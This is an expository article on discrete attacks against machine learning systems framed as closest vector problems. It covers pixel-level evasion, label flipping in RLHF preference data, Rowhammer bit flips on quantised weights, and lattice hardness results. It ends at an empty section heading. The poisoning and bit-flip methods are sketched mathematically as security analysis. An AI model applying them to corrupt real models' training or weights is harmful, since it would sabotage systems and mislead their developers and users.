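# The closest vector problem and lattice relaxations for integer attacks on machine learning

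## Background: attacks in whole steps, lattices and relaxations

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training fits the weights to a collection of examples. The operator then deploys the model, which turns new inputs into outputs, such as a label for a photograph or the next word of a text. Attackers can interfere at several points in this process, but in digital systems they can often make changes only in whole steps. A pixel can go up by one grey level, a training label can flip from "yes" to "no", and a stored weight can move to the next value that its format allows. An attack is discrete if its allowed changes are separate choices like these, with nothing in between.

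In some discrete attacks, the effects of the steps add up. Choosing the best combination of steps is then a closest vector problem, which means finding the point of a regular grid that is nearest to a given target. Such grids are called lattices. Number theorists have long studied them and cryptographers use them, so many algorithms already exist.

### Inputs, training data and stored weights

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks on a deployed model from attacks during training.

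In an evasion attack, an attacker alters the input to a deployed model so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input, called an adversarial example, often looks unchanged to a person. Each pixel in an 8-bit greyscale image is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so the attacker can change 131 to 132 but not to 131.4. Researchers have mostly ignored this constraint and treated pixels as continuous. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the usual routine, which is to solve the continuous problem, round every pixel to the nearest integer and, if rounding has weakened the attack, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. Rounding rarely mattered for an older attack that changed pixels by 10% of their range, or about 25 grey levels, but it did matter for the paper's own attacks, which made much smaller changes. *Taking Care of The Discretization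 Problem* (2019) distinguishes "real" adversarial examples from "integer" ones because a real example can stop fooling the model once it is converted back into a valid image.

A poisoning attack takes place during training. Its simplest discrete form is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels of some training examples but not the examples themselves. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites an early case from 2011, in which Biggio and colleagues flipped labels to mislead support vector machines, an older type of classifier. A more recent target is the preference data that developers use to fine-tune language models. Each record holds two candidate answers and a label for the one that a person preferred. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can reverse some of these labels but cannot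 add or remove records. Each label is either flipped or left unchanged, so an attack on n comparisons is a list of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for every label to flip.

The attacker can also change the weights of a finished model in computer memory, leaving inputs and data alone. Vassilev and colleagues' index of attacks has no separate entry for this; the closest is model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the parameters. Developers often store weights in coarse number formats to save memory, a practice called quantisation. According to example code in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), the 7-billion-weight language model Llama 2 takes about 26 GB at 32 bits per weight and about 3.3 GB at 4 bits.

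Four bits distinguish 16 values. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, give the formula for signed-integer weights of any bit width. For four bits b₃b₂b₁b₀ it reads

q = −8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀,

and the weight itself is q times a fixed step size. The levels run from −8 to 7 and are evenly spaced. Flipping one bit moves the level by 1, 2, 4 or 8. For instance, the code 0011 stands for 3, and flipping its leading bit gives 1011, which stands for −5. Moving from 3 up to the very next level, 4, takes three flips, because the code for 4 is 0100. So an attacker who pays per bit and an attacker who pays per level have different problems to solve, even on the same weight.

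Some 4-bit formats have unevenly spaced levels, so an attack on weights stored in them is discrete, but the available values do not form a regular grid. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) attacks language models in one such format, the floating-point format FP4. In one common lookup table for FP4, the codes 0000, 0001, 0100 and 0010 stand for 0, 0.0625, 4 and 8.

Attackers can flip bits in real hardware. In the best-known technique, Rowhammer, the attacker reads neighbouring rows of a memory chip so rapidly that charge leaks out of the cells in between. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, did this on an Nvidia graphics card and cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80% with a single flip. Those models used 16-bit floating-point weights, which one well-placed flip can change enormously, whereas a 4-bit integer weight can move by at most 15 levels.

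The choice of bits matters a great deal. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), up to 64 flips at random positions left the median accuracy of most models virtually unchanged. Xu and colleagues used 50 chosen flips to reduce the score of an 8-bit version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B from 65.7% to 7.6% on a test of school mathematics. The experiments and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why attackers treat choosing steps as an optimisation problem.

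### Measuring the size of a change

The attacker usually wants the largest effect for the smallest change. One way to make this precise is to fix the effect and minimise the change, as when Yang and colleagues look for the fewest label flips that produce a chosen model. Another is to fix a budget, say at most K flips, and find what is achievable within it.

Attackers want small changes for different reasons. A small change to an image escapes human notice, and every extra bit flip in hardware takes effort. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, point out that smallness is partly a convention of the field. Early attackers of spam filters might rewrite a whole e-mail, and a machine that no human is watching is as vulnerable to large changes as to small ones.

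A norm is a rule that assigns a size to a vector, that is, to a list of numbers. Suppose an attacker changes three pixels by 3, −4 and 0 grey levels. Serban and colleagues list three measures in common use:

- The L0 norm counts the entries that are not zero. Here it is 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.)
- The L2 or Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squares. Here it is √(9 + 16) = 5.
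- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4.

The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values, gives 7. The best attack depends on the choice of norm. Minimising L0 favours a few drastic changes, while minimising L∞ favours faint changes everywhere. For label flips, every entry is 0 or 1, so L0 and L1 both equal the number of flips.

A norm can also measure how badly an attack misses its goal. The attack's effect and the effect the attacker wants are often both vectors, and the norm is taken of their difference, called the residual. An attack with a large residual is useless even if it needs few flips.

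### Lattices, and good and bad bases

Two vectors in the plane that do not lie on one line through the origin generate a lattice, the set of all points you can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate the crossings on a sheet of squared paper. The vectors (2, 0) and (1, 2) generate horizontal rows of points spaced two units apart, with each row two units above the last and shifted one unit to the right.

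A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some linearly independent vectors, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. These vectors are called a basis of the lattice. Without independence, the combinations may not form a grid. For example, whole-number combinations of the steps 1 and √2 on a number line come arbitrarily close to every point.

One lattice has many bases. Consider (5, 2) and (7, 3). Both are long and point in almost the same direction, and it is not obvious that they generate much of anything. But

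3·(5, 2) − 2·(7, 3) = (15 − 14, 6 − 6) = (1, 0)

−7·(5, 2) + 5·(7, 3) = (−35 + 35, −14 + 15) = (0, 1).

Every integer combination of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is therefore also an integer combination of (5, 2) and (7, 3). Both bases generate the same lattice, which consists of all integer points of the plane.

The two bases are not equally useful. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are a good basis because they are short and perpendicular. The vectors (5, 2) and (7, 3) are a bad one because they are longer and only about 1.4 degrees apart. The lattice point nearest to the target (0.4, 0.4) is the origin, about 0.57 away. In the good basis, the target's coefficients are 0.4 and 0.4, which round to 0 and 0 and give the origin. In the bad basis, they are −1.6 and 1.2, which round to −2 and 1 and give the point (−3, −1), about 3.7 away from the target. The rounding errors are no larger in the bad basis, but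 its long, nearly parallel vectors magnify them.

In two dimensions, anyone can find the better basis by drawing the lattice. This is impossible in hundreds of dimensions, so computers use basis reduction algorithms. The standard one is the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm (LLL).

### Integer programs and relaxations

An integer program is a problem in which we maximize or minimize a quantity, usually a weighted sum, under constraints that include the requirement that the unknowns must be whole numbers. If only some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, the program is mixed-integer.

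As a small example, suppose that flipping the first, second or third of three training labels raises some score by 6, 5 or 4 points, and that the effects add up. The attacker needs at least 8 points and wants to flip as few labels as possible. Let xᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to minimise x₁ + x₂ + x₃ subject to 6x₁ + 5x₂ + 4x₃ ≥ 8. No single flip is enough but any two are, so the minimum is 2. One can check all eight combinations of three labels, but a hundred labels have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, which is too many to check.

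A relaxation is an easier problem made by dropping or loosening constraints. The usual relaxation lets each unknown take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the example into a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even with very many unknowns. The optimum is x = (1, 0.4, 0), or 1.4 flips. An attacker can't make 0.4 of a flip, but the answer has two uses.

It suggests an attack. Rounding to the nearest whole numbers gives (1, 0, 0), which scores 6 and fails, while rounding up gives (1, 1, 0), which scores 11 and succeeds. Rounding doesn't guarantee a successful attack, so the attacker has to test each candidate against the original problem.

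The relaxed problem also gives a lower bound on the number of flips. Every real attack satisfies the relaxed constraints, so none can use fewer than the relaxed minimum of 1.4 flips. Since flips come in whole numbers, every successful attack needs at least 2. A defender can rely on this bound even if all the attacks tried so far were weak. In the example, the candidate (1, 1, 0) uses exactly 2 flips, so it is optimal.

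The bound comes from the true optimum of the relaxed problem. An algorithm that finds only a fairly good relaxed solution may still lead to a good candidate, but the value it finds is not a bound on what attackers can do. Bounds can also be weak. Suppose the attacker needs exactly 8 points. No subset of 6, 5 and 4 adds up to 8, so no attack exists, but (1, 0.4, 0) solves the relaxed problem because 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. A solution to the relaxed problem therefore doesn't show that an attack exists, although the lack of one proves that none does.

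One can instead keep the unknowns as whole numbers but let them fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Then 8 = 2·6 − 4 is an exact solution, but it is meaningless as an attack because it requires flipping the first label twice and the third label −1 times. Yang and colleagues start with this kind of relaxation because it lets them use lattice algorithms, then add a penalty that discourages such coefficients. Fractional and lattice relaxations thus fail in different ways, and a fix for one may not work for the other.

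### What NP-hardness means

Many integer programs are NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that fast. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. Yang and colleagues note that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether any set of label flips reaches a given target within a given tolerance.

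If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm is both fast and correct on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but particular instances can still be easy. Suppose a hundred possible label flips have the effects 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, and the attacker wants to hit an exact total. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations of flips, but the attacker can find the right one by writing the total in binary and flipping the labels where a 1 appears. A real dataset may be closer to this case or to the worst one, and we cannot tell which from the NP-hardness of the general problem.

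## When an attack is a closest vector problem

Suppose an attacker can make n different changes, and making change i once has an effect that one can write as a vector vᵢ. If the effects add up, making each change i zᵢ times has the total effect z₁v₁ + … + zₙvₙ. Set the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V, the effect matrix, and this sum becomes Vz. An attacker who wants the effect t then has to

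minimise ‖Vz − t‖ over all vectors z of whole numbers.

The residual is ‖Vz − t‖. Weisstein's *Closest Vector Problem* defines the closest vector problem (CVP) in the same terms, as finding the point of the lattice {Bz} nearest to a target t, where B is an integer matrix with linearly independent columns.

Most attacks also have a box constraint, which keeps each zᵢ between a lower and an upper limit. A label flip happens once or not at all, so its limits are 0 and 1. The box can greatly change the answer. Suppose change A has the effect (2, 1), change B has the effect (1, 3), and the target is (4.1, 1.9). Making change A twice gives (4, 2), with a residual of 0.14. If each change can happen only once, the best choice is change A alone, which leaves a residual of 2.28.

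Often the objective also includes a penalty λ for each change used. The attacker then minimises ‖Vz − t‖² + λ·(number of nonzero zᵢ). With the same two changes, each available once, and the target (3, 4), making both changes hits the target exactly and gives an objective of 2λ. The objective is 5 + λ for change B alone and 25 for no changes. So the best attack is to make both changes if λ is below 5, only B if λ is between 5 and 20, and neither if λ is above 20.

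CVP proper has neither a box nor a price, so an algorithm for plain CVP solves only a relaxation of the attacker's problem. (For 0/1 choices, Yang and colleagues build the price into the lattice itself by adding coordinates.)

### Three conditions

An attack takes this form if it meets three conditions:

- The attacker's choices are whole numbers, such as a count of grey levels, or a 0 or 1 for each label.
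- The effects add linearly. Making a change twice has twice the effect of making it once, and no change alters the effect of another.
- The attacker aims at one particular effect t, known in advance.

The effects of discrete choices don't always add. They do in a 4-bit integer weight, because each bit flip changes the level by an amount that doesn't depend on the other bits. For instance, the three flips that take a weight from level 3 to level 4 contribute +4, −2 and −1. In the floating-point format FP4, the change can depend on the other bits. Flipping the sign bit lowers a weight of 4 by 8 and a weight of 6 by 12, so no fixed column of V can describe the flip.

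In preference poisoning, the effects of an attack can be exactly additive, which is unusual. Yang and colleagues prove that in log-linear models, a simple class of language model, flipping one preference label adds a fixed vector to the gradient, which lists how fast the training loss changes as each weight changes. The vector is the same whatever the model's current weights, so the columns of V are exact. They prove the same for reward models, which score answers, when the scores are linear in the model's weights. Developers then train a language model to earn high scores. The lattice formulation covers only the reward model's training, and the effect on the language model depends on this later training.

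The target effect in this attack is also a single vector. Training ends where the gradient is zero, so an attacker who wants it to end at a chosen model must flip labels whose effects cancel the gradient at that model. The condition still holds if any effect within ε of t is good enough, because the attacker can find the smallest residual and compare it with ε. It fails if the acceptable effects form a large set with no natural centre, as when an attacker wants an image misclassified and doesn't care how.

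Attacks outside machine learning can also have a single target. *Database Reconstruction from Noisy Volumes* (2020) describes an attack on the database program SQLite. The attacker watches the processor's cache to learn how many rows a query returns. These counts are noisy, but the true counts obey known linear relations and so form a lattice point. The attack uses the fplll library to find the lattice point closest to the measurements. The mathematics is the same, although the integers here describe a secret rather than a set of changes.

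### The smallest change with an exact effect

Some attackers need an exact effect and want the smallest change that produces it. They have to

minimise ‖δ‖ over all vectors δ of whole numbers with Wδ = y,

where δ lists the changes, W is their effect matrix and y is the required effect. At first sight this is not a CVP, because it has no target to approach. For a matrix W of whole numbers, it becomes one in two steps.

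Suppose r is any integer solution of Wδ = y. If δ is another, then W(δ − r) = y − y = 0, so the two solutions differ by an integer change with no effect. Conversely, adding an integer change with no effect to r gives another solution. These changes form a lattice, called the kernel lattice of W, because their sums and differences also have no effect and, as *Introduction to Lattices* (Nguyen, 2024) points out, every subgroup of the integer vectors is a lattice. *On polynomial-time solvable linear Diophantine problems* (Aliev, 2019) states the general result that the set of integer solutions is either empty or the kernel lattice shifted by r.

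The attacker therefore wants the vector k in the kernel lattice that makes r + k as short as possible. The length of r + k is the distance from k to −r, so finding k is a CVP with target −r.

The equation 3δ₁ + 5δ₂ = 4 has the integer solution r = (8, −4). Its kernel lattice consists of the integer multiples of (5, −3). The multiple closest to −r = (−8, 4) is (−10, 6), at a distance of 2.83. Adding it to r gives (−2, 2), the shortest integer solution. The next shortest is (3, −1), with length 3.16. Without the integer requirement, the shortest solution is about (0.35, 0.59). This rounds to (0, 1), which doesn't satisfy the equation because it makes the left side 5 instead of 4.

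Aliev notes that a computer can find an integer solution r and a basis of the kernel lattice, or show that no solution exists, in polynomial time. For example, 3δ₁ + 6δ₂ = 4 has no integer solution, because the left side is always a multiple of 3. Finding the shortest solution is a closest vector problem. A box constraint can make it hard to find any solution at all. If the unknowns must also be nonnegative, the problem is NP-hard even for a single equation.

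If W has real-valued entries, the kernel lattice may contain only zero. For example, δ₁ + √2·δ₂ = y has at most one integer solution, because two different solutions would make √2 rational. For most y it has none, so minimising the residual makes more sense than requiring an exact effect.

### Related problems

CVP has several close relatives, and an algorithm or a theorem for one of them may not carry over to another.

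Subset sum is the problem of picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. For example, given 14, 9, 7 and 5, one can reach 21 as 14 + 7 or as 9 + 7 + 5. The problem is a single equation that must hold exactly, with every unknown equal to 0 or 1. Most of the difficulty comes from the 0/1 constraint, since without it 3·7 = 21 would be a solution. *The Two Faces of Lattices in Cryptology*, a survey, treats subset sum as a special case of finding small solutions to linear equations, an old use of lattice reduction. Subset sum differs from CVP in that any exact solution is acceptable and approximate solutions don't count.

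In the hidden subset sum problem, the numbers themselves are secret. Someone who sees the sums 3, 7 and 10 might guess that the hidden numbers are 3 and 7 and that the last sum contains both. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a multidimensional version of this problem to attack decentralised federated learning, in which participants train models together without pooling their data. A protocol called secure aggregation shows each participant only a weighted sum of its neighbours' models, but participants who collude can compare their sums. In tests on images, tables and text, the attack recovered the individual updates of honest participants. It uses lattice reduction but is not a CVP, because the attacker knows neither V nor z, whereas in a CVP the attacker knows V and looks for z.

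Sparse approximation means approaching a target with as few columns as possible, usually with real coefficients. Suppose the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the target is (2.5, 2.5). With real coefficients, 2.5 times (1, 1) reaches the target exactly. With integer coefficients, the smallest possible residual is about 0.71, which 2 times (1, 1) achieves. If the coefficients must be 0 or 1, getting that close takes all three columns. Yang and colleagues describe label flipping as binary sparse approximation, because the coefficients can only be 0 or 1 and the attacker wants few flips.

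Making few changes and making small changes are different aims, even when the unknowns are integers. The shortest integer solution of 3δ₁ + 5δ₂ = 30 is (5, 3), with length 5.83. The solution (0, 6) has length 6 but only one nonzero entry. *Optimizing Sparsity over Lattices and Semigroups* (2019) studies integer solutions with few nonzero entries.

The nearest codeword problem comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111 and the receiver gets 101. The nearest codeword is 111, which differs in one position. Codewords add modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0 and adding the same word twice does nothing. Construction A turns a code into a lattice, and *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses it to generate test problems. The lattice consists of all integer vectors whose remainders modulo 2 form a codeword.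 For the code above, these are the triples whose entries are all even or all odd. The lattice points nearest to (1, 0, 1) are (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), and both reduce to the codeword 111. The effects of flipping different labels add as ordinary numbers, not modulo 2, so label flipping is not a problem about codes, even though flipping a label twice restores it.

Binary least squares has the same objective as CVP, but restricts every unknown to 0 or 1. In the example with changes A and B and the target (4.1, 1.9), the CVP solution makes change A twice, while the binary least-squares solution makes it once. *Qubo model for the Closest Vector Problem* (2023) translates CVP into a binary problem. It first shifts the target by a lattice vector into the parallelepiped spanned by the basis. Only finitely many lattice points can then be nearest, so binary digits can encode their coefficients.

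A codebook is a finite list of vectors with no arithmetic structure. A language model has one that contains a vector, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Suppose "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and "car" has (0, 1). Their sum, (1, 1), need not be the embedding of any word. In a lattice, the sum of two points is always another point, and algorithms such as LLL depend on this. Finding the nearest codebook entry needs no such algorithm, because a computer can measure the distance to each of 100,000 entries. Replacing many words at once is harder because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of words replaced, but the embeddings still do not form a lattice.

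### Pixels: an easy lattice and a difficult region

Images look ideal for lattice methods because pixel values are integers. If the effect of a change is the change in the pixels itself, V is the identity matrix and the lattice consists of all integer vectors. Micciancio (2024), in *Introduction to Lattices*, calls this the simplest lattice and obtains all others from it by linear transformations.

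In this lattice, rounding solves CVP exactly. The squared distance to the target is a sum with one term per pixel, so one can minimise each term separately. For example, the integer point nearest to (0.4, 1.7, −2.6) is (0, 2, −3). The limits of 0 and 255 also apply to each pixel separately, so finding the valid image closest to a real-valued image is trivial.

The attacker, by contrast, can use any image that the classifier mislabels, so the target is a whole region. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack accordingly. The input x is a vector of d entries from H, a discrete additive subgroup such as the integers. An attack of magnitude L tries to change the classification by adding a vector δ to x, where δ has entries in H and Euclidean length at most L. The model is robust at x if it assigns x + δ the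 same class as x for every such δ.

Nguyen defines a lattice as a discrete additive subgroup, so the possible attacks are the lattice points in a ball, but the definition of an attack has nothing that corresponds to the target t. Even a small ball can contain many candidates. A colour image in CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets in the paper, has 3,072 integer values. With L = 1 there are 6,145 candidates, including no change. With L = √2, which also allows two values to change by one level each, there are about 19 million.

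Lin and colleagues use the definition to prove that a defence works. Their classifier labels many copies of the input, each with random integer noise added, and returns the most frequent label. The label frequencies give a radius within which no integer attack can succeed. They chose not to round continuous noise to integers, partly because the rounding error is hard to account for in a proof.

A closest-vector formulation can mislead even when the region of successful attacks is a half-plane. Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs and its label changes if 3δ₁ + 5δ₂ ≥ 3. The attacker wants the shortest integer vector δ that satisfies this inequality. The shortest real solution is 3·(3, 5)/34, or about (0.26, 0.44), with length 0.51. If the attacker uses this point as the CVP target, the exact solution is (0, 0), which lies outside the region and leaves the label unchanged. The vector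 (1, 0) does change the label, because 3·1 + 5·0 = 3, and no integer attack is shorter, because every nonzero integer vector has length at least 1.

Since the coefficients are integers, solving a CVP for each possible score can fix the formulation. The shortest integer vectors with scores of 3, 4 and 5 are (1, 0), (−2, 2), as above, and (0, 1). A score of 6 or more requires a length of at least 6/√34, or about 1.03, so the search can stop at 5. The best attacks are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of length 1. This method works for one inequality with small integer coefficients. With thousands of real-valued coefficients, there are far too many possible scores to check, and the region in which a neural network assigns a given label has no such simple description.

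In some classification tasks, the defender is the one who has to solve the closest vector problem. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) constructs a task with two classes, the vectors of a lattice and the vectors of a shifted copy of it. An attacker moves an input slightly off its lattice. Someone who knows a trapdoor, which is a certain matrix of short vectors, can undo the perturbation by finding the closest lattice vector. A robust classifier therefore exists, but finding one without the trapdoor is computationally hard, even though an ordinary classifier for the same task is easy to learn. The task was made for the proof, so the result is weak evidence about classifiers of photographs.

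### More columns than dimensions

CVP assumes that a closest lattice point exists. If V has more columns than rows and the entries are real numbers, this is usually false. The smallest example is V = [1, √2], for which Vz = z₁ + √2·z₂. Let the target be 0.5:

| z₁ | z₂ | Vz | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.4142 | 0.0858 |
| −8 | 6 | 0.4853 | 0.0147 |
| −49 | 35 | 0.4975 | 0.0025 |

The residual can get arbitrarily small but never reaches zero, so for any answer an algorithm returns, there is a better one with larger coefficients. The set {Vz} is dense, so it is not a lattice.

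According to Nguyen, integer combinations form a lattice if the vectors are linearly independent or if all their entries are rational. Computers store only rational numbers, so in practice the second condition is formally met, but this helps an attacker little. If √2 is rounded to 1.414, the combinations become the multiples of 0.002, which include the target 0.5. Reaching it takes at least 250 copies of the second column and −353 of the first, so an attacker who can make each change only once can't use this combination.

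Yang and colleagues introduce their relaxation by calling {Vz} a lattice, where V is a real-valued matrix with one column per comparison and one row per feature of the model. This is correct when the columns are linearly independent, as are the 20 random columns in 64 dimensions in one of their synthetic tests, but it is generally wrong when a dataset has more comparisons than features. Their algorithm avoids this problem because the coordinates it adds for the penalty make the columns independent for any V.

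A box constraint also ensures that a best solution exists. If each of the n unknowns is 0 or 1, there are at most 2ⁿ possible effects, so one of them must be closest to the target. The original attack therefore has a best solution even when its integer relaxation has none.

### Neural networks

In a neural network, the effect of a change generally depends on the other changes and on the current weights. For example, a ReLU, a common kind of unit, might output max(0, δ₁ + δ₂ − 1). Raising only one input from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both gives 1. An attacker who measures each change separately would fill V with zeros and wrongly conclude that no attack can work.

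The usual remedy is to linearise the network, replacing it with the linear function that best matches it near the current point. This works well for small enough changes. A continuous attacker can take smaller steps until the approximation is accurate, but a discrete attacker cannot take a step smaller than one. Measuring the effects again after each change helps, but it produces a new effect matrix each time, so the attack is no longer a single CVP.

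Yang and colleagues examine which parts of the log-linear analysis of preference poisoning still hold for neural networks. Flipping a label still shifts the gradient by a vector with an exact formula, but the vector now varies with the weights. The attacker can compute these vectors at the target model's weights and use them as the columns of V. If some set of flips then cancels the gradient at those weights, the cancellation is exact. In the log-linear case, the regularised loss has a single minimum, and a small residual guarantees that training ends near the target. A neural network's training loss can have many points with zero gradient, so an attacker could solve the closest vector problem perfectly and training may still produce a different model.

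## How hard the closest vector problem is, and what that says about attacks

Attackers who have written an attack as a closest vector problem (CVP) still have to solve it. CVP is NP-hard, and so is finding even a roughly closest point. Concluding from this that defenders are safe from integer attacks requires several further premises, most of which are doubtful.

### Why exact CVP is NP-hard

The proof starts from subset sum, which is itself NP-hard. Let a₁, …, aₙ be positive whole numbers and s the required total. Build a lattice with one basis vector for each number. The vector for aᵢ has n + 1 entries: a 2 in position i, the number aᵢ in the last position, and zeros elsewhere. The target is (1, …, 1, s). For whole-number coefficients z₁, …, zₙ, the squared distance from the lattice point to the target is

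(2z₁ − 1)² + … + (2zₙ − 1)² + (a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ − s)².

Each 2zᵢ − 1 is odd, so its square is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if zᵢ is 0 or 1. The squared distance is therefore at least n, and it equals n exactly when every coefficient is 0 or 1 and the chosen numbers add up to s. Finding the closest lattice point and measuring its distance thus answers the subset-sum question.

For the numbers 4, 6 and 9, the basis vectors are (2, 0, 0, 4), (0, 2, 0, 6) and (0, 0, 2, 9). If the total is 13, the target is (1, 1, 1, 13). Adding the vectors for 4 and 9 gives (2, 0, 2, 13), which differs from the target by (1, −1, 1, 0). The squared distance is 3, so some subset sums to 13. No subset sums to 12, because the possible sums are 0, 4, 6, 9, 10, 13, 15 and 19. For that total, (2, 0, 2, 13) is still a closest lattice point, but its squared distance is 4. Using the 6 twice gives exactly 12, but the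 coefficient 2 adds 9 to the squared distance instead of 1, for a total of 11.

The extra coordinates act as a box constraint. Since 1 lies halfway between 0 and 2, the coefficients 0 and 1 add the same amount to the distance from the target, and all other integer coefficients add more.

The same lattice works for the L1 norm and for every other norm that adds up p-th powers of the entries, with p at least 1. It fails for the L∞ norm. In the example with the total 12, the difference is (1, −1, 1, 1), whose largest entry is 1, the same as if a subset did add up to 12. Doubling the last coordinate of every vector, including the target, fixes this, because missing the total by 1 then produces an entry of size 2. Kreuzer (2023), in *Hardness of Lattice Problems*, gives computer-checked proofs for all these norms. When Kreuzer and Nipkow (2023) formalised the L∞ case, they found and corrected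 several errors in the published proofs.

### Approximate solutions

An algorithm has approximation factor γ if the lattice point it returns is never more than γ times as far from the target as the closest lattice point. Researchers study such algorithms using a yes-or-no problem called GapCVP. The input is a lattice, a target and a radius r, with the promise that the distance from the target to the lattice is either at most r or more than γr, and the problem is to decide which. An algorithm with factor γ solves GapCVP, because the point it returns is within γr of the target if the distance is at most r, and only then. So if GapCVP is NP-hard for some γ, approximating CVP within γ is NP-hard too.

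The subset-sum proof shows almost nothing about how hard it is to approximate the closest vector. The smallest squared distance is n if a subset with the target sum exists, but it can be as small as n + 1 if none does. For n = 1,000 the two distances differ by 0.05%, so an algorithm guaranteed only to come within 1% of the best distance could not reliably distinguish the two cases.

Van Emde Boas proved in 1981 that exact CVP is NP-hard. In 1997 Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk proved that approximating CVP within any constant factor is also NP-hard. They also showed that, for every fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate CVP within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) unless NP has quasipolynomial-time algorithms, which are only slightly slower than polynomial. According to the survey chapter *Inapproximability Results for Computational Problems on Lattices*, they used techniques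 from the PCP theorem, which concerns proofs that one can check by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. By 2003 Dinur, Kindler, Raz and Safra had extended the hardness result to a factor of n^(a/log log n) for some constant a > 0, assuming only P ≠ NP. The exponent a/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this factor eventually falls below n^c for every fixed c > 0.

The first hardness result for a fixed power of n that assumes only P ≠ NP appeared on 1 August 2026 in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It shows that approximation within n^(1/400) is NP-hard. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the proof. People then prepared the manuscript with the same model, which also wrote a computer-checkable version in the proof language Lean. Zhao Song improved the exponent twice within weeks. *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within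 n^(1/8−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword* (2026) raised it to any number below 1/8, and *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^(1/2−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword* (2026), last revised on 26 August, raised it to any number below 1/2.

For a lattice of rank n = 1,000 (one with 1,000 basis vectors), n^(1/400) is about 1.02, n^(1/8) about 2.4 and n^(1/2) about 32. OpenAI's factor, n^(1/400), reaches 2 only when n is 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. It is important because it grows as a fixed power of n.

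### From a logical formula to a lattice

OpenAI's proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The proof turns the list into a CVP in three steps.

The proof first translates the formula into equations modulo 2. It represents each assignment of true and false to the variables by a polynomial over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Each variable has its own point, where the polynomial equals 1 if the variable is true and 0 if it is false. Tables of zeros and ones record the polynomial's values at all the other points, with a 1 marking the value at each point. One table covers the whole formula, and each clause has another table for every way of satisfying it. The equations force the tables to agree with one another and to behave like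 tables of polynomials.

If the formula is satisfiable, the equations have a solution with one 1 per point in the main table and one per point for each clause. If it is not satisfiable, every solution has at least about M^(1/200) times as many ones, where M is the number of table entries. This is because a solution with fewer ones would mark only a few values at most of the points, and one could then reconstruct polynomials from those values and read off a true-or-false assignment that satisfies every clause.

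The next step turns the equations into a nearest codeword problem, much as the kernel lattice turns an attack with an exact effect into a CVP. The solutions of the same equations with zeros on the right-hand side form a code. Given any solution y of the original equations, finding the solution with the fewest ones means finding the codeword nearest to y.

The last step uses Construction A to turn the code into a lattice, whose points reduce to codewords modulo 2. In coordinates where y agrees with a codeword, that codeword's lattice points differ from y by an even number, which can be 0, and in the other coordinates they differ by an odd number, at best 1 or −1. So the squared distance from y to the lattice equals the number of disagreements with the nearest codeword. Taking the square root turns the factor M^(1/200) for codes into M^(1/400) for Euclidean distance. The L1 norm involves no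 square root, and Weisstein accordingly gives the factor as n^(1/200).

The lattices in this proof are enormous. Let N be the sum of 100, the formula's length, its number of variables and its number of clauses. The finite field has about N²⁰⁰ elements, and each table has an entry for nearly every pair of them, so even the shortest formula produces a lattice of rank around 10⁸⁰⁰ or more. Song's first paper uses a much smaller field. In one version, which gives the factor n^(1/26), the rank grows roughly as N¹³, which is still about 10²⁶ for N = 100. The subset-sum proof, by contrast, turns a problem with n numbers into a lattice of rank n, so exact CVP inherits its difficulty from problems of ordinary size. The new results on approximation describe how difficulty grows with rank, and they don't show how hard any particular lattice of rank 1,000 is.

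### The barrier near √n

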